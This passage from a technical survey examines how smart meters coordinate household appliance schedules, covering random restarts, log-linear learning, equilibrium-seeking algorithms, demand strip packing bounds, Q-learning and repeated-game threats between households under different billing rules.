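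A simpler remedy is to start again. The meters plan before the day begins, so they can run best responses from several random schedules and keep the cheapest result. If one run finds the cheapest schedule with probability p, then k runs find it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the four-household game, p is two thirds, so at least one of three runs succeeds 96% of the time. In the six-household game that Najy and colleagues simulated, p was only 5.7% for the cheapest schedule, so 50 runs would find it with a probability of about 95%. In the same game, 25 runs would find the lowest PAR with a probability of 99%.

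Fresh starts take more time but require no new information. In Barbato and colleagues' 50-home simulation where each appliance scheduled itself, a run took 8 seconds, so 100 runs would take about 13 minutes. But the meters usually can't verify that the best result so far is optimal, unless the load is perfectly flat. In a large game, even many runs may miss the exact optimum.

### Log-linear learning

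In log-linear learning, the household whose turn it is usually picks the cheapest slot but sometimes picks a dearer one. Suppose F(s) is the total cost if the household runs its load in slot s while the others stay where they are. The household then chooses slot s with probability

P(s) = exp(−b × F(s)) ÷ Σₖ exp(−b × F(k))

where the sum is over all the slots it could use. The number b sets how sensitive the household is to cost. At b = 0 it chooses at random, and when b is very large it almost always plays a best response.

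In the poor equilibrium of the four-household game, the total cost is 136 cents. Suppose b is 0.25 for each cent of cost. If A gets a turn, moving would raise the total to 146 cents, so A moves with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^2.5), or 7.6%. If C gets a turn, moving would raise it to 178 cents, so C moves with a probability of only 0.003%. Once A has moved, C or D will probably move the other way and complete the trade.

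If a randomly chosen household updates at each step, the share of time that the game spends at schedule x approaches

π(x) = exp(−b × F(x)) ÷ Σᵧ exp(−b × F(y))

where this sum is over all schedules. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, credit this formula to Blume (1993). It holds because a household choosing between two schedules x and y picks them in the ratio exp(−b × F(x)) to exp(−b × F(y)). If the game already spends time at x and y in that ratio, moves from x to y are exactly as frequent as moves from y to x, and the shares stay the same. Physicists know the same process as Glauber dynamics, according to *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012).

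The formula favours cheap schedules, whichever schedule the households start from. The table shows its results for the four-household game. The last column gives the average number of single-household updates needed to get from a poor equilibrium to a flat one.

| b | Time at PAR 1 | Time at PAR 1.25 | Time at higher PARs | Updates to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 16% | 12% | 12 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 6% | 1% | 41 |
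| 0.5 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 450 |
| 1 | 99.98% | 0.02% | Less than 0.01% | 66,000 |

Best responses reach PAR 1 in only two thirds of runs. Log-linear learning does better when b is 0.25 or more, but a higher b makes escape from an equilibrium slower, because the households have to make a costly move before they can make a profitable one. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010) also studies how good the long-run outcome is and how long the process takes to get close to it, but for other games.

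The households also never settle on a schedule. At b = 0.25, about 1.5% of updates change a household's slot even in the long run, and half of those changes raise the total cost. This is harmless if the meters use the rule only for planning, since they can stop after a set number of updates and use the cheapest schedule found. They can also raise b gradually. If households applied the rule to their actual appliance runs from day to day, they would pay more each time a change raised the total cost.

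The meters need the hourly totals and the cost function, as they do for best responses, but they have to compare total costs, not their own households' bills. Household A pays 5/16 of the total cost and C pays 3/16, so a 16-cent rise in the total adds 5 cents to A's bill and 3 cents to C's. If both meters applied the same b to their households' bills, C would experiment more than A, and the long-run formula would no longer hold. Each meter can recover the total cost by dividing its household's bill by that household's share of the energy.

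The formula also assumes that households move one at a time and know the cost of every option. In *Revisiting log-linear learning*, Marden and Shamma (2012) ask how far these conditions can be relaxed if the aim is only to spend most of the time at the best value of the potential, not to match the formula exactly. Maddux and colleagues analyse a variant in which a player compares its current option with one alternative, and find a similar guarantee on speed. They also show that the method tolerates small errors in the costs players observe.

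Their main result is the first bound on the time log-linear learning needs in any potential game. Suppose N players have A options each and the potential is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the expected potential comes within ε of its best value after about

N² × A⁵ × (Aᴺ ÷ ε)^(1 ÷ max(ε, Δ))

updates, where Δ is the difference between the best and second-best values of the potential. For 10 appliances with 24 start times each, an ε of 0.1 and a smaller Δ, this is well over 10¹⁰⁰. The bound covers the worst case and does not predict how long a typical household game would take. But Maddux and colleagues point out that no general bound can avoid growing exponentially with the number of players, because finding the best value of an arbitrary potential is NP-complete.

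Identical households make the problem easier, because only the number of households in each slot matters. The term Aᴺ in the bound then becomes Nᴬ. For a thousand households and 24 slots, this reduces the term from about 10¹³⁸⁰ to 10⁷², which is still far too large for the bound to be a useful guarantee.

### Algorithms for indivisible charging

Control engineers have designed algorithms for games that mix divisible and indivisible choices, but mostly to find any equilibrium rather than the best one. *Charging plug-in electric vehicles as a mixed-integer aggregative game* (Cenedese, Fabiani and colleagues, 2019) models cars that share a charging station. Each car decides when to plug in, which is an all-or-nothing choice, and how much energy to take from the grid or return to it, which is divisible.

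The station picks one car at a time and sends it the current prices and the number of free charging points. The car computes its best response and switches to it only if the switch saves at least a small amount ε. Because the game has an exact potential, if every car keeps getting turns, the process ends at a schedule where no car can save ε or more by changing its own plan. In a simulation with six cars, five charging points and 48 half-hour slots, the process settled after about 25 updates.

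This is best-response dynamics with a stopping rule, so it can get stuck in the same way. Cenedese and colleagues note that the order in which the cars update strongly influences the outcome and the speed. Even the schedule that minimizes their potential may not be the cheapest. When two cars charge together, each raises the other's bill, and the total cost includes this effect twice but the potential includes it only once.

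*Proximal-like algorithms for equilibrium seeking in mixed-integer Nash equilibrium problems* (Fabiani, Franci and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty for changing a player's schedule. The player minimises its cost plus τ times a measure of how far the new schedule is from the old one, and τ shrinks towards zero as the process continues. Fabiani, Franci and colleagues prove that any schedule the process settles on is an equilibrium, or an approximate one if players solve their own problems only approximately.

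With divisible choices, τ could stay constant, because a player can make a small change with a negligible penalty. An indivisible appliance has to move all at once. If moving it saves 1 cent but the penalty is 2 cents, the household won't move it, even though it is not playing a best response. The penalty therefore has to disappear eventually.

The penalty only makes moving less attractive, so it does not help households escape a poor equilibrium. Each update can also be slow because the player has to solve an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. But in tests on 50 random markets with 20 firms and 100 products per firm, half of them indivisible, an update took about 0.08 seconds on average and the exact version settled in fewer than 30 iterations.

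*Distributed coordination for seeking the optimal Nash equilibrium of aggregative games*, by Ma, Lei and colleagues (2022), presents a method that aims for the best equilibrium but requires divisible choices. Each player repeatedly makes a small adjustment to its decision to lower its own cost, and a smaller one to lower a shared social cost. The weight on the social cost shrinks over time so that it doesn't pull players away from equilibrium, but slowly enough to steer them towards the best one. Players learn the averages they need by exchanging estimates with their neighbours.

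The proof requires decisions that can take any real value, individual costs that are convex in each player's own decision, and a strongly convex social cost. In such games the equilibria form a connected set, so players can move gradually from one to another. A simulation with five cars and three time periods had many equilibria because the price depended on demand in only one period, and the cars converged to the best equilibrium. Players with indivisible appliances can't move gradually between equilibria, because these are separate schedules with costlier schedules in between.

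For divisible loads under daily-share billing, a method like this could not lower the total cost, because every equilibrium already minimizes it. It could only select among the equilibria on other grounds, such as fairness. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) considers fairness in a game where cars with divisible charging share a limited capacity. The choice depends on whether costs are comparable between owners. If they are, the weight each owner puts on a full battery is meaningful information, but two owners' weights can't be meaningfully compared if each owner's cost is defined only up to its own scale.

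Another approach is for each car to guard against total demand differing from what it expects. In the charging game of *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026), where cars can charge at up to 2 kW between 5 pm and 10 am, the price of anarchy falls to 1 at one level of caution, so the cars reach the lowest social cost without a central planner. Someone would have to find that level and get every car to adopt it. Charging is again divisible in this game.

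### Scheduling by a central computer

Under daily-share billing, all households want the same schedule, and Najy and colleagues question what households gain by computing it separately. They could instead send their requirements to the utility, which would compute the schedule. The households would give up privacy and control over their schedules, but the utility could then target the peak directly instead of the total cost.

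Computer scientists call this problem demand strip packing. Each appliance has a fixed power and running time, cannot be interrupted and must finish within the day. The task is to choose start times that minimise the peak. *A Tight (3/2 + ϵ)-Approximation Algorithm for Demand Strip Packing* (Eberle, Hommelsheim and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time method that guarantees a peak of at most 3/2 + ε times the lowest possible, for any chosen ε above zero. The method runs two algorithms designed for different cases and keeps the better schedule, because deciding which case applies may be hard.

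No polynomial-time method can guarantee a ratio below 3/2 unless P = NP. Suppose every appliance draws 1 kW and their running times add up to two days. A peak of 2 kW is possible only if the appliances can be split into two groups whose running times each fill one day, which is the number partitioning problem again. Otherwise the peak is at least 3 kW. A method that guaranteed a ratio below 3/2 would therefore find a 2 kW schedule whenever one exists, which would solve the partitioning problem.

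A better guarantee is possible if the running time may grow with the number of slots, which is reasonable for a single day. *Hardness and Tight Approximations of Demand Strip Packing* (Jansen, Rau and Tutas, 2024) gives a method with a ratio of 5/4 + ε and proves that no such method can get below 5/4 unless P = NP. The proof constructs cases where it is hard to decide whether a peak of 4 is possible. Because all loads are whole numbers, a method with a ratio below 5/4 would have to find a peak of 4 whenever one exists.

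Even the weaker guarantee rules out the outcome described earlier, in which three two-slot appliances stop at twice the lowest possible peak. With ε below 1/2, the 3/2 + ε method must find the flat schedule, because no schedule has a peak between 1 and 2 kWh.

These guarantees apply when every appliance can run at any time of day and there are no fixed loads. Liu and colleagues allow each appliance its own time window and minimise the sum of Lᵅ over all slots, with α above 1. They also consider the harder case, where requests arrive during the day and the scheduler must decide without knowing what comes next. The worst-case ratio of their method's cost to the lowest possible cost grows with the logarithm, raised to the power α, of the longest running time divided by the shortest, but does not depend on how much the appliances differ in power.

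Putting each new load in the emptiest permitted slot can cost much more than the optimum. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which the permitted slots become scarcer as loads arrive. In a version with eight slots, the first four 1 kWh loads can go anywhere, and the rule puts them in four different slots. The next two loads can use only those four slots, and the last two can use only the two slots that the previous pair chose. Four slots end up with 3, 3, 1 and 1 kWh and the other four stay empty, so under C(L) = L² the cost is 20 cents. A scheduler that knew all the requests in advance would put 1 kWh in every slot, for 8 cents. With more slots, the ratio between the two costs approaches 3.

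*Online Demand Strip Packing* (Bruchhold, Eberle and colleagues, 2026) studies the peak when appliances arrive one by one and the scheduler can't change a start time once it has set it. The paper's algorithm groups appliances of similar power and packs alternate groups from the beginning and the end of the day, so that leftover loads from neighbouring groups are less likely to coincide. It guarantees a peak of at most 4.263 times the lowest possible peak. An earlier result for one-slot loads implies that no deterministic method can guarantee less than 1.88 times in this setting. Collecting all requests the evening before can therefore lower the peak considerably in the worst case.

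### Learning from one day to the next

Households that run the same appliances every day could also learn from their past bills. Najy and colleagues suggest Q-learning, a method in which a household keeps an estimate Q(s) of the bill for each schedule s. After using schedule s for a day, it updates the estimate:

new Q(s) = old Q(s) + a × (today's bill − old Q(s))

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest bill gets. The household usually picks the schedule with the lowest estimate but occasionally tries another. The household doesn't need to know the tariff or anything about other households.

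Najy and colleagues acknowledge that Q-learning is slow, especially with many players. A household with the 331,776 schedules that Smets counted for four appliances would need more than 900 years to try each one for a day. Scheduling each appliance separately would be much faster, but the bill for any schedule would still keep changing as other households experiment.

Households that learn from their own bills may not escape a poor equilibrium either. Suppose the four households are at the poor equilibrium and each tries the other slot on a random 10% of days. A's average bill is 45.18 cents on days when it stays in its usual slot and 47.68 cents on days when it switches. Switching is more expensive because C or D rarely switches on the same day. A therefore learns to stay, as do the other three. The experiments also raise A's average bill, which would be only 42.50 cents if nobody experimented.

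Combining log-linear learning with Q-learning may help. *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning* (2023) does this for games in which today's choices also affect future conditions. It notes that earlier methods for such games, based on best responses or on the other players' past behaviour, guarantee only that play reaches some equilibrium, which may be inefficient for the group.

Repeated play also creates new equilibria, because households can base today's choice on what others did before. By the folk theorem, any combination of average bills possible in the game can be sustained in an equilibrium of the repeated game if each household pays less than the lowest bill it could guarantee itself whatever the others did, and if households care enough about future bills. Najy and colleagues point out that this creates infinitely many equilibria and makes bullying possible.

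Their three-slot game shows both possibilities under hourly-share billing. The two households prefer different equilibria and could alternate between them, for average bills of 8.25 and 32.50 cents.

But household 1 could also keep slot 3 for itself and demand that household 2 run its shiftable load in the crowded slot 2 on 30% of days and in slot 1 on the rest. Their bills would then average 6.75 and 40.50 cents a day. If household 2 refused, household 1 could move its own load to slot 2 permanently, and household 2 would then pay at least 41.25 cents a day. Giving in is therefore slightly cheaper for household 2, even though the average total cost is 17% above the minimum. Carrying out the threat would raise household 1's own bill to 15 cents a day, but the basic folk theorem does not require the threat to be credible.

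Daily-share billing gives households a common interest, which removes the motive for such threats. Najy and colleagues therefore expect strategic behaviour to matter mainly when interests conflict.
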